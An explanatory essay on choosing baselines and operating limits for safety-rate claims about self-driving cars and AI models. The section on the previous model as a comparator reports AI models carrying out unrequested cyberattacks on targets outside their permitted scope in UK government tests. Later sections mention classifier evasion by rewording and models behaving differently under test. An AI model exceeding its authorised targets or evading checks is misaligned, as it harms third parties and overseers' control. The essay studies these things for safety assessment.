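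A city that wants fewer crashes should compare self-driving cars with all drivers, since those are the drivers they will replace. A sober, attentive person deciding whether to drive or take a driverless taxi needs a comparison with sober, attentive drivers. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warns that a single human average can hide differences in experience, impairment and driving conditions.

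### Sober drivers and their missing miles

Police often record whether a driver in a crash had been drinking, but nobody records how many miles people drive sober, so researchers cannot calculate a crash rate for sober drivers directly. Distraction is harder to account for because police may not know about it even after a crash.

It is still possible to put a limit on how much this matters. Let $r$ be the crash rate for all drivers, $c$ the share of crashed vehicles whose own driver was impaired or inattentive, and $m$ the share of miles that such drivers cover. The crash rate for everyone else is

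$$r_{\text{attentive}} = r\,\frac{1-c}{1-m}.$$

Since $m$ cannot be negative, this rate is at least $r(1-c)$. The table applies the formula to Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and its human benchmark of 3.77. It assumes that both groups of drivers leave the same share of crashes unreported.

| Share of crashed vehicles with an impaired or inattentive driver | Waymo's reduction if such drivers cover almost no miles | If they cover 10% of miles | If they cover 20% of miles |
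|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75% | 77% | 80% |
| 50% | 64% | 68% | 72% |
| 70% | 41% | 47% | 53% |

Waymo's advantage over sober, attentive drivers would disappear only if at least 82 percent of the crashed vehicles had an impaired or inattentive driver. That share is implausible for alcohol and less clearly implausible for distraction, but Waymo's lead over attentive drivers is probably still large. Not knowing how many miles impaired and inattentive drivers cover would matter much more for a car that was only slightly better than the average driver.

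### Waymo's ideal driver

Waymo's researchers avoid the problem by simulating an attentive driver, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), for collision-avoidance tests. Kusano and colleagues point out that no such driver exists, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road. The researchers also simulate the model braking, swerving left and swerving right, then keep the best result, whereas a real driver has to choose one.

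In simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, the NIEON model prevented 62 percent of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 percent, according to The Robot Report. Waymo (2022) found that its software did better than the model on both measures. Since NIEON is a much stricter standard than the average driver, this is good evidence that Waymo's software reacts well in emergencies.

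But NIEON starts each simulated emergency at the speed and position the automated car already had. If the car was following too closely, the model starts out too close as well. The comparison therefore cannot show which of them gets into fewer emergencies.

### Newer cars and professional drivers

Some of the difference between Waymo and human drivers could come from the vehicle, since Waymo's fleet is newer than most cars on the road. The Swiss Re study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles therefore used two human comparators. As *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports, Waymo's reductions were:

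| Type of claim | Compared with all drivers | Compared with drivers of the latest vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 92% | 90% |

These percentages imply that drivers of the latest vehicles, which have modern driver-assistance features, caused about 14 percent fewer property-damage claims and about 20 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general, though rounding makes both figures uncertain by several points. The newer vehicles therefore explain little of Waymo's lead. The study does not separate the effect of the car from the effect of who buys it, but Waymo's claim rate is far lower either way.

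For a passenger choosing between two taxis, the natural comparison is with a professional driver. Waymo says no public source has both crashes and mileage for taxi or ride-hail drivers across a wide range of outcomes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* compares Waymo with ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, but the comparison is based on only about 14 Waymo crashes, a count with a 95% interval from about 8 to 23.

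### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for automated cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) explains that the law already uses this standard to judge whether a person is driving safely. The Act also requires that automated cars make British roads safer overall.

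The standard came after a long disagreement. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had proposed three options:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- safer overall than the average human driver

Everyone who responded agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed on how much safer. When the previous government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56 percent of respondents supported it and 39 percent opposed it.

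The IIHS study shows how hard the "no fault accident" option would be to meet if regulators took it literally. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of its 64 reportable driverless crashes. That is one such crash per 5 million miles, or about one in seven lifetimes of driving for someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 60 years. Most drivers could truthfully claim a cleaner record, but only because they drive far fewer miles.

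In June 2026 the government published draft principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft sets the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers and lists ten principles about behavior, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic laws. The consultation ran until September 9, and BIBA (2026), the British Insurance Brokers' Association, expects the final statement to go before Parliament in 2027. In October the department was still analyzing the responses, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. The Act's standard is already law, but the principles for applying it are not yet final.

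Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard was too low for machines that never get tired, and worried that it would reduce public acceptance. The Department for Transport replies that the standard is already higher than the average driver's, that nobody has defined a measurable higher one, and that a stricter one would delay the benefits. The standard also matches the one in the UN regulation. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, supports it but wants more guidance on what it means.

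The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results, local collision data are unreliable in places, and crash figures arrive too late to help with the first authorization. These are good reasons not to make authorization depend on a crash rate, but weaker reasons for having no numerical target later, because the Act also requires an annual assessment of whether the fleet is meeting its safety aims.

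For now the department assumes that if each car behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. This requires the same step from test scenarios to a crash rate that Waymo could not justify with its collision-avoidance tests alone. Under the draft, any human data used for comparison should also be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Waymo's experience suggests that the mileage for such drivers will be hard to find.

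The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, defines a careful and competent driver more concretely, as someone good enough to enter the training program for driving examiners. Researchers could recruit such people and compare their behavior, such as following distance, with that of the cars on the same routes. This would not work for crashes, because 100 of them driving 10,000 miles each in a year would cover a million miles, over which even average drivers in Phoenix have only about two injury crashes.

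### RAND's case for releasing cars early

A strict comparator can also lead to more deaths if it keeps useful cars off the road. In 2017 Kalra and another RAND researcher, David Groves, compared policies that would allow automated cars once they were 10, 75 or 90 percent safer than the average American driver. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* describes a model of 500 scenarios for how the cars might be introduced, adopted and improved. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that the 10 percent policy could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. In the long run, that policy saved more lives than either stricter one in every combination of conditions the researchers explored.

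The early cars would save few people. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* cites 35,200 American road deaths in a year. If automated cars did a tenth of the driving, they would prevent about 350 deaths a year if they were 10 percent safer, and about 3,200 if they were 90 percent safer. The larger benefit depends on the assumption that cars improve faster once they are on the road. If early release brought the 90 percent car forward by five years, it would save about 16,000 lives at that level of use. If developers could improve their cars just as quickly through simulation and small pilots, waiting would lead to far fewer additional deaths.

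Critics can also object that nobody could tell when a car had reached the 10 percent threshold. By the formula in Kalra's own 2016 paper, showing a 10 percent reduction in deaths takes 51 billion miles. A fleet that did a tenth of American driving would cover that distance in about two months, so a mistake about the cars' safety would show up quickly. But a fleet would need years to grow that large, and people would be riding in the cars in the meantime.

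Strigini's concern about who bears the risk of early release also applies here. Suppose drunk drivers account for 2 percent of miles and 30 percent of deaths, counted per driver involved. Sober drivers then have about 71 percent of the average death rate, while the early cars have 90 percent of the average. A sober person who switched to such a car would face about a quarter more risk, even though replacing a random selection of drivers would reduce deaths. This car would not be allowed on the road under the British standard.

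Public reaction could also undo the benefits, as the Uber and Cruise crashes showed. In Britain, a DG Cities survey cited by the Department for Transport found that support could increase significantly if the cars were safer than a careful and competent driver. RAND makes a strong case against waiting for nearly perfect cars, but a weaker one for releasing them once they are 10 percent safer than the average driver. That margin is too small to measure before release and may leave careful drivers worse off.

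### Human professionals as a comparator for AI

For a chatbot that gives medical advice, the nearest equivalent of a careful and competent driver is a doctor. *First, Do NOHARM* (2025) tested doctors and 31 language models on 100 real cases in which a primary-care doctor had consulted a specialist. Experts rated how appropriate or harmful each of 4,249 possible actions would be, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, with three ratings per action. In 22 percent of cases, the worst model recommended a course of action that could cause severe harm. The best models outperformed generalist physicians by 9.7 points on the study's safety measure (95% interval, 7.0 to 12.5).

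About 77 percent of the models' errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test the patient needed. A grader that looks only for dangerous statements would miss most of these. The cases were also difficult enough for a doctor to seek help, so the 22 percent rate of dangerous answers does not apply to ordinary medical questions. The comparison with physicians is more informative than the rate, because the models and physicians faced the same cases.

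A comparison on identical cases can still be unfair. Microsoft's *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. A doctor or a model read a short summary, asked for more information or tests, and made a diagnosis. A system built on OpenAI's o3 model was right in 80 percent of cases, while generalist physicians averaged 20 percent. But the physicians had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, and many would have referred such patients to a specialist. The study shows that the system is very good at hard diagnostic puzzles, but it did not measure how often doctors misdiagnose difficult cases in practice.

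In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines against a checklist and found that the methods were often too weak or too poorly documented to support claims that a model outperforms people. They recommend that researchers explain which people they chose and why, test people and models under comparable conditions, and report enough detail for others to judge the difference.

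Even a careful study of this kind is too small to measure rare errors. If doctors made a dangerous mistake in 1 consultation in 1,000, experts would have to review about 96,000 consultations to find the 96 mistakes needed to estimate that rate to within 20 percent. For drivers, the missing data are the miles that careful drivers cover, but for doctors even the mistakes often go unrecorded, because most consultations leave only brief notes. The developer has complete transcripts of its model's conversations but nothing similar for doctors.

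The right comparison also depends on what people would have done without the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 2 percent of cases, doctors do so in 1 percent, and people relying on their own judgment make dangerous decisions in 5 percent. If 80 percent of users would otherwise have had no advice and 20 percent would have seen a doctor, the overall error rate falls from 4.2 percent to 2 percent. But the people who would have seen a doctor now face twice the risk. A developer can reduce this problem by encouraging them to see the doctor anyway.

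### The previous model as a comparator

The previous model is the easiest comparator for a developer to use, because it can run both models on the same test. It also detects changes that a fixed pass mark might miss. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's models simulated hacking tasks with a defined set of permitted targets. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside that set, in 29.2 percent of runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent. (A supply-chain attack reaches its victims by tampering with software that they install.)

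If AISI ran both models equally often, the smallest number of runs that fits these percentages is 48 each, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. Chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in 100 tests, so Astra was very probably more likely to attack on these tasks. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which screen for hacking, so neither figure is the rate customers would experience.

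A rule that each model must be no worse than the last would have caught this increase. But if OpenAI released Astra anyway and used it as the next baseline, a model that attacked in 25 percent of runs would count as an improvement.

The baseline can also rise gradually. Suppose a developer allows each new model a failure rate up to 10 percent higher than its predecessor's, to leave room for measurement error. If every model reaches that limit, the failure rate after $k$ releases is $1.1^k$ times the original, or 2.6 times after 10 releases and almost 10 times after 24. Researchers who run drug trials use the term biocreep for the same problem, in which a series of drugs, each slightly worse than the last, can end with one that barely works.

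Requiring "no statistically significant increase" in failures over the previous model can still let failure rates rise from model to model if the tests are small. Suppose a model fails in 1 conversation in 1,000 and its successor fails 20 percent more often. In 10,000 conversations with each, we would expect 10 and 12 failures, and a test at 95% confidence would have only about an 11 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the test misses it, the successor becomes the baseline for the next test.

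The simplest remedy is to run the same reference model in every later test, so that the total of many small increases in the failure rate is visible. Comparing with the best earlier model is stricter, but the best observed rate is usually partly luck, so a new model that is just as good may fail the comparison. Neither remedy helps if the reference model was unsafe.

### Behaviors with no human rate

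Some AI failures have no useful human comparison. Researchers can try to measure how often drivers crash or doctors give bad advice. But nobody has a comparable rate for how often employees given a routine task attack outside companies unprompted, and people can't copy themselves to another computer. Even a known rate of employee sabotage might not be a suitable limit for AI, because thousands of copies of one model can make the same mistake at the same time.

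For these behaviors the developer needs an absolute limit. According to Kusano and colleagues, ISO 34502, the standard for scenario testing, includes two approaches. One sets a maximum rate, such as "less than once per x hours", and the other compares the car with a reference driver.

A developer can use the amount of harm it will tolerate to calculate a limit on how often its agents attack. Suppose agents perform a billion tasks a year, one unrequested attack in 1,000 causes serious harm, and the developer will accept one such harm a year. Then attacks may happen in at most one task in a million. If 1 task in 10,000 gives the agent an opportunity to attack, it may take at most 1 in 100 of those opportunities.

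If AISI's simulated tasks were typical of such opportunities, Sol's 6.3 percent would be about six times the limit and Astra's 29.2 percent about 29 times. Comparing the two models with each other shows only that Astra's rate is 4.6 times Sol's. But the limit applies to the whole system, including its safeguards. If classifiers stopped 99 percent of the attacks, the rates would fall to about 0.06 percent for Sol and 0.3 percent for Astra, both under the limit.

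An absolute limit on harm also becomes stricter as use grows. With ten times as many tasks, the agent could attack on only 1 opportunity in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, while the rule "no worse than the last model" would permit ten times as much harm. Testing would still be manageable. By the rule of three, demonstrating the 1 in 100 limit takes about 300 simulated opportunities without an attack, and demonstrating the 1 in 1,000 limit takes about 3,000.

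The main objection is that someone has to choose the tolerable number of harms. The frequency of opportunities is also a guess until the agents are in use, and if that guess is off by a factor of ten, so is the limit. Relying on the previous model does not avoid these serious problems, because it means accepting whatever level of harm that model happened to cause.

Kusano and colleagues argue that car developers can use both approaches together, because a good overall rate can hide poor performance in particular situations. An AI developer could likewise require a new model to have an overall failure rate below an absolute limit and to do no worse than a fixed earlier model on each kind of task.

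## The conditions a rate claim covers

A failure rate is an average over the conditions in which it was measured, so a system can be under a limit in one setting and over it in another. For cars, the starting point is the operational design domain (ODD), the operating conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function". These include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) quotes this definition from SAE J3016, the standard that also sets the levels of automation.

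An ODD records the conditions engineers designed the system to handle, which can be much wider than the conditions the evidence covers. Waymo's ODD in California is an example. The left column below comes from Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the state, and the right column comes from its public safety page.

| Condition | Waymo's approved ODD in California | Waymo's crash comparison |
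|---|---|---|
| Roads | Freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots | Surface streets only |
| Speed | All speed limits | Those on surface streets |
| Weather | All rain and fog, but no driverless operation with widespread snow or ice on the road | Cities without appreciable snow |
| Time | Day and night | Day and night, with no adjustment for the hour |
| Place | Mapped parts of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego and Sacramento | Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta |

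Waymo leaves freeways out of its statistical comparison because it has driven too few miles on them. Its figure of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles therefore provides no evidence about freeways and only indirect evidence about San Diego.

Some regulators require test miles to match the ODD. California's Department of Motor Vehicles asks makers of light vehicles to certify at least 50,000 test miles "throughout the intended operational design domain" before it permits deployment. For driverless trucks the total is a million miles, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, and up to 400,000 of them may come from other places if the ODD there was comparable. Requiring the miles to match the ODD is right, but 50,000 miles is very few. Even with no injury crashes, it would give a 95% upper bound of 60 injury crashes per million miles, about 16 times Waymo's benchmark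 for human drivers. If 2 percent of the miles were in heavy rain, only 1,000 miles would provide evidence about heavy rain.

### How a car stays inside its ODD

The simplest boundary is a geofence, a line on the map that the car's software will not plan a route across. The car only has to compare its position with the map, so anyone with its location records can check whether it crossed the line. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that the state's new rules also let emergency officials impose temporary geofences, ordering a company's fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes.

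Weather and light need monitoring. For a car that parks itself, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance define each condition numerically. Heavy rain, for example, starts at 0.77 centimeters an hour, and the worst of five grades of fog starts when visibility drops below 60 meters. Sensors measure these values as the car drives, and software uses them to estimate how far to trust the car's detection of obstacles. Choosing the limits is harder than checking them. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also had a program learn limits from simulated drives. One of its rules, read literally, allows fast driving in heavy rain when the fog is thicker and forbids it when the fog is thinner. That rule more likely reflects an accident of the simulated data than something true of parking.

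If a car ends up outside its ODD anyway, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, usually by pulling over and stopping somewhere safe. Waymo claims in its filing that its system is designed to do this. Waymo can also narrow the operating limits for some or all of its cars at any time, for instance in certain weather, without changing the state-approved ODD.

### Why an average hides a rare condition

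Suppose a car has 0.6 injury crashes per million miles in ordinary weather and 6 in heavy rain. In a city where 1 percent of its miles are in heavy rain, its overall rate is

$$0.99 \times 0.6 + 0.01 \times 6 \approx 0.65.$$

In a city where 10 percent of miles are rainy, the same car has a rate of 1.14, about 75 percent higher than in the first city. Publishing the first city's rate without its share of rainy miles would mislead people in the second.

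A large mileage total can include too few miles in a rare condition to show that the car is safe there. If 0.1 percent of Waymo's 271.3 million miles had been on roads with standing water, the sample for those roads would be about 271,000 miles. Even with no injury crashes in those miles, the upper bound on the rate for such roads would be 11 injury crashes per million miles, three times the human benchmark for all roads.

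### Floods

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The water swept it into a creek in San Antonio, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026).

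Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. This kind of recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, which the company can remedy with software or new limits while keeping the cars. Waymo's interim remedy used weather controls and new maps to keep the cars off fast roads at risk of flooding, but did not change the driving software.

A month later the new limits failed in Atlanta. Waymo said the streets flooded before the National Weather Service had issued an alert, which is one of the inputs to its weather monitoring. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes a ride in which a car carrying Rachael Knudsen, one of the newspaper's videographers, got stuck three times. The first time, it was trying to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church parking lot. It then drove into a flooded road at normal speed, and later chose the deeper of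 two lanes under a bridge. Waymo did not answer when AJC asked how a car would respond to a flood with another cause, such as a burst water main.

Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, and Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reported a wider pause within days. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, said in Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* that pausing was the responsible choice in the short term, but that a robotaxi service cannot last if it stops working in bad weather.

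Pauses also remove difficult miles from the company's record, while the human benchmark still includes miles driven in storms. The effect on Waymo's figures is probably small. If 2 percent of human miles are in storms, and crashes are twice as common per mile then, leaving those miles out would lower the benchmark by about 2 percent. But a company that paused in every kind of difficult weather would gain much more, and its rate would cover only driving in good weather.

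### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's ODD included freeways as well as rain. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 times that Waymo cars drove into closed construction zones. Six were in Phoenix, one on April 11 and five on April 19, where the cars drove past ramp-closure signs. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The software had either failed to recognize the zone or given more weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

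Waymo stopped freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles in June, updated the software, and began to return to freeways on June 25. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on Waymo's filing with NHTSA, counts eight more cars that entered closed lanes between October 1 and November 6. Waymo then narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, but another three drove into a marked zone on November 9.

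On November 11 the California DMV barred driverless Waymos from all freeways in the state until Waymo shows that its corrections work. The DMV found that the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo stopped freeway driving in its other markets too. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times) reports two more recalls, which cover 4,488 vehicles according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

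Waymo says none of the autumn incidents on closed lanes caused a collision or an injury, so they add nothing to its crash count, and its crash comparison excludes freeways anyway. In November, a reader could find a state regulator describing Waymo's freeway driving as an imminent hazard and a company page showing 82 percent fewer injury crashes. Both could be accurate because they concern different roads.

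The incidents were also clustered, with 12 of the 13 spring incidents happening on two days. Cars that run the same software and meet the same cones will tend to make the same mistake, so their failures are not independent. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures without an entry to show that its cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000. Those would have to be different closures, because seven cars that handle the same one correctly provide little more evidence than one car.

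The other November recall concerned a Waymo that stopped for a police officer directing traffic by hand. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from view, and the car drove on and hit another vehicle. This can happen in good weather on a mapped street, so the hazard would not appear in a list of roads, speeds and weather. ISO 21448 covers such cases in its category of unknown hazardous situations.

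### Tesla's miles between crashes

Waymo at least compares its cars with human drivers on the same kind of road. Tesla compares the average distance its cars drive between crashes with its driver-assistance software on to the average for all driving in the United States. It claims that its cars go several times as far between crashes, based on billions of miles. Tesla also publishes a figure for its own cars with the software off, which is a fairer comparison because the vehicles are similar.

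Critics object that drivers use the software disproportionately on freeways, where crashes per mile are less common, and that Teslas are newer than the average car. Suppose, for illustration, that people have 1 crash per million miles on freeways and 4 on other roads, and do a third of their driving on freeways. They average 3 crashes per million miles, or one every 333,000 miles. Assisted cars that are exactly as safe on each kind of road, but do 90 percent of their driving on freeways, would average 1.3 crashes per million miles, or one every 769,000 miles. If newer vehicles also crash 15 percent less often, the distance rises to about 905,000 miles. The assisted cars would appear 2.7 times as safe even though the software had not made them any safer.

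When a driver takes over in heavy rain, the hardest miles also drop out of the assisted total, just as they drop out of Waymo's total when it suspends service. The driver prevents some crashes too, so the figures measure the software and a supervising driver together and cannot support a claim about the software driving alone.

These objections do not show the software is unsafe, and a large enough gap could remain after correcting for all of them. The road mix seems the most serious objection, since having a newer car seems to make less difference. In the Swiss Re study, drivers of the latest vehicles made only 14 to 20 percent fewer insurance claims than drivers in general. A fair test would compare assisted Teslas with human drivers of similar cars on the same roads in the same weather.

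### An ODD for a language model

A language model has no roads or weather, but its failure rate also depends on the conditions of use. Consider an invented assistant that a pharmacy chain offers its customers. Its ODD might look like this:

| Condition | Limit | How the company checks it |
|---|---|---|
| User group | Signed-in adult customers | Account records, although a child can use a parent's account |
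| Languages | English and Spanish | A language detector, less reliable on short or mixed messages |
| Topics | Orders, opening hours and the label directions of non-prescription medicines | A classifier that reads each message |
| Tools | The order database and a library of medicine labels | The list of tools in the software |
| Permissions | Reading only | Access controls on both databases |
| System prompt | One fixed text of standing instructions | Comparison with the stored file |
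| Safeguards | Filters on messages and replies, always on | Logs |

A claim that respects these limits is much longer than "the assistant is wrong less than once in 100,000 conversations":

> Over three months, the assistant stated a dose higher than the one on the label in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations (95% upper bound). This bound comes from 300,000 conversations with no failures, in which a program compared every dose with the label. The conversations had at most 20 messages and were with signed-in adult customers, in English or Spanish, about orders, opening hours and the label directions of non-prescription medicines. The model could read the order database and the label library but change neither. The system prompt stayed the same and both filters were on throughout. The claim does not cover prescription medicines, other languages, or customers trying to make the assistant fail.

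The 300,000 conversations don't support the claim if any of these conditions is removed. The last exclusion is the most concerning because the company cannot keep such customers out.

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for agents. They define the operational design domain (ODD) as a certified set of states of the world, with five parts. Three come from existing work on vehicles and robots: the physical surroundings, what the sensors can perceive, and context such as time of day. They add governance (who may authorize what) and social norms such as privacy. Inside the ODD, further limits set the agent's level of autonomy, the tools it may use, and how long it may act before a checkpoint.

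Their example is a care robot that a language model directs to visit three rooms. Before the robot acts, a check blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and allows the robot to use a dim corridor only at reduced speed. The check always returns yes or no. Outside the operational design domain (ODD), the agent must drop part of its plan, hand over to a person, or stop safely.

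This check is the second of three layers. The first checks the plan against the user's wishes and the rules, and the third controls movement. If each layer works 99 percent of the time, all three work at least 97 percent of the time. To keep the total failure rate below one in a million uses, each layer would have to fail less than about once in 3 million uses. The safeguards that Bensalem and colleagues review fall far short of this. One of the better ones prevents unsafe actions in over 90 percent of cases with coding agents. The paper presents an argument and a sketch of an untested system, and it lists estimating these probabilities among the unsolved problems.

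Developers already set limits of this kind. In September 2026, OpenAI restricted access to GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities, which made the user group and the safeguards part of the conditions of use. Use with the cyber classifiers on and use with them off need separate claims. AISI tested Astra with the classifiers off, so its results cannot support a claim about ordinary customers. A low rate with the classifiers on would be equally poor evidence about users who work without them.

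### Topic boundaries and geofences

The pharmacy assistant's tools, permissions, system prompt and filter settings are four of its seven limits, and they are as easy to check as a geofence because the company can record them exactly. The limit on topic is harder to check because a classifier has to classify each question as being about label directions or about a prescription, and it will sometimes be wrong.

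Let $u$ be the share of conversations that are outside the ODD, $s$ the share of those that the classifier stops, and $r_{\text{in}}$ and $r_{\text{out}}$ the failure rates inside and outside. The overall rate per attempted conversation is

$$r = (1-u)\,r_{\text{in}} + u\,(1-s)\,r_{\text{out}}.$$

Suppose 5 percent of conversations fall outside the ODD, the classifier stops 98 percent of them, and the assistant fails in 1 in 100 of those that get through. That adds 1 failure per 100,000 conversations, as many as the scoped claim allows inside the ODD. The claim could be true while customers experienced twice the failure rate it states.

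Attackers make this worse because they choose their input. If each new wording of a forbidden request has a 2 percent chance of getting past the classifier, and the chances are independent, someone who tries ten wordings has an 18 percent chance of success.

Only the outer edge of Waymo's ODD is a line on a map. Software must also judge from imperfect data whether a lane is closed or a road is flooded, and it made mistakes on both in 2026. In those cases the car's boundary was as fallible as a chatbot's topic filter. But the map still excludes whole classes of situation with near certainty, whereas anyone who can type a message can send a chatbot anything.

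A developer can deal with part of this by changing what the claim covers. If the pharmacy claims a rate over every conversation its classifier let through, whatever the topic, anyone with the records can tell which conversations the claim covers, and leaks count as failures instead of exceptions. The rate will be higher, but it will be the one customers experience.

A developer can limit what a narrow product does, even though it cannot limit what people ask. An assistant with read-only access cannot cancel an order, however someone words the request. The pharmacy could also require every dose in a reply to match the label library exactly, and use a simple program to block any other number. The claim about doses would then hold for hostile users too, as long as the program recognizes every dose, including one written out in words or split across two messages. Verifying that the program does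 this is a much smaller task than verifying the behavior of the whole model.

This works for products with a short list of permitted actions and answers that a program can check. It makes the assistant somewhat less useful, since it will refuse reasonable questions that the library does not cover. It works poorly for a general chatbot, whose customers want it to discuss anything, or for a coding agent that needs permission to change files. For those products, a developer can still fix the tools, permissions and safeguards exactly. The developer should also report failure rates separately for the languages, topics and kinds of user that it can distinguish, with the number of conversations behind each rate.

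## When earlier evidence stops counting

A failure rate describes past use, even when its conditions are carefully stated. Applying it to next month assumes that the system, its users and the pattern of failures will stay roughly the same. The best argument against using self-driving cars as a guide to AI is that these assumptions hold fairly well for cars and badly for language models. A developer may replace the model, one fault may cause hundreds of failures, users may hunt for weaknesses, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

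### A different system under the same name

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions of its software. Waymo pools the miles because splitting them by version would reduce the statistical power of each comparison. It also says that recent driving makes up more of the total than older driving, and that safety researchers often pool data even across manufacturers, for example to estimate the effect of automatic emergency braking. Waymo addresses the safety of each new release separately, in its safety case.

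*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is stricter and says that test miles support a claim only about the version that drove them. It says that reusing evidence from earlier versions is probably infeasible for machine-learned components, because engineers cannot explain how those components work.

A pooled average can hide a bad version. Suppose Waymo released software that doubled its rate of injury crashes and ran it for a month, or about 17 million miles. It would have about 23 such crashes instead of 11, but its overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.71 per million miles, an increase that looks like chance. But Waymo now drives enough miles to check each month separately. If it investigated every month with 18 or more injury crashes, it would catch the bad version 87 percent of the time and raise a false alarm in about 4 percent of ordinary months.

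This check fails for rarer harms. Waymo's cars have had about three crashes in total that caused a serious injury or a death, so a version twice as dangerous on that measure would have a 69 percent chance of finishing the month without such a crash.

Cruise faced this problem after its car dragged a pedestrian in 2023. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the company estimated that a similar collision could have recurred every 10 million to 100 million miles before the software update. To show by driving alone that the update brought the rate below one in 100 million miles, Cruise would need to drive about 300 million miles without such a collision. Testing the new software in a staged version of the situation that exposed the fault is much quicker.

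Evidence of danger stays relevant longer than evidence of safety. After a Cruise car hit a bus, the company recalled the earlier software versions that had the same fault, as Cruise's *Why we do AV recalls* explains. A known failure counts against every later version until engineers show that they have removed the cause. A clean record carries over only if nothing important has changed in the car or its surroundings. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) studies a car that stays in one city as autumn and winter change to spring and summer. The assessor can use the earlier miles to shorten the new test, but needs a reason to believe that the new season is no more dangerous.

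Language models change more often and less visibly than cars' surroundings do. OpenAI's replay study alone covered four releases in about seven months. Companies can also alter a model's behavior between releases by editing its system prompt or replacing the model behind an unchanged name. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas talk to ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same programming interface, and found that the model's behavior had reversed completely.

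They also found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the ChatGPT website as through the programming interface, which researchers normally use for tests. Each condition had only 14 conversations, so the size of these differences is uncertain. But a gap that large is a good reason not to apply a rate measured on one interface to the other.

Outsiders may not know that a system has changed. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to Claude models every day. On six days in September, the model served as Sonnet 5 reported a later knowledge cutoff, wrote comments about 16 percent longer and rated proposed reforms differently. This suggests Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration on those days.

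A change of settings can matter as much as a new model. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small open model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the model behaved like one trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model behaved steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a model could pass its safety tests in one setting and cause harm in another. Kaplan caused the change deliberately in two small models, so the study does not show how often it happens in commercial ones.

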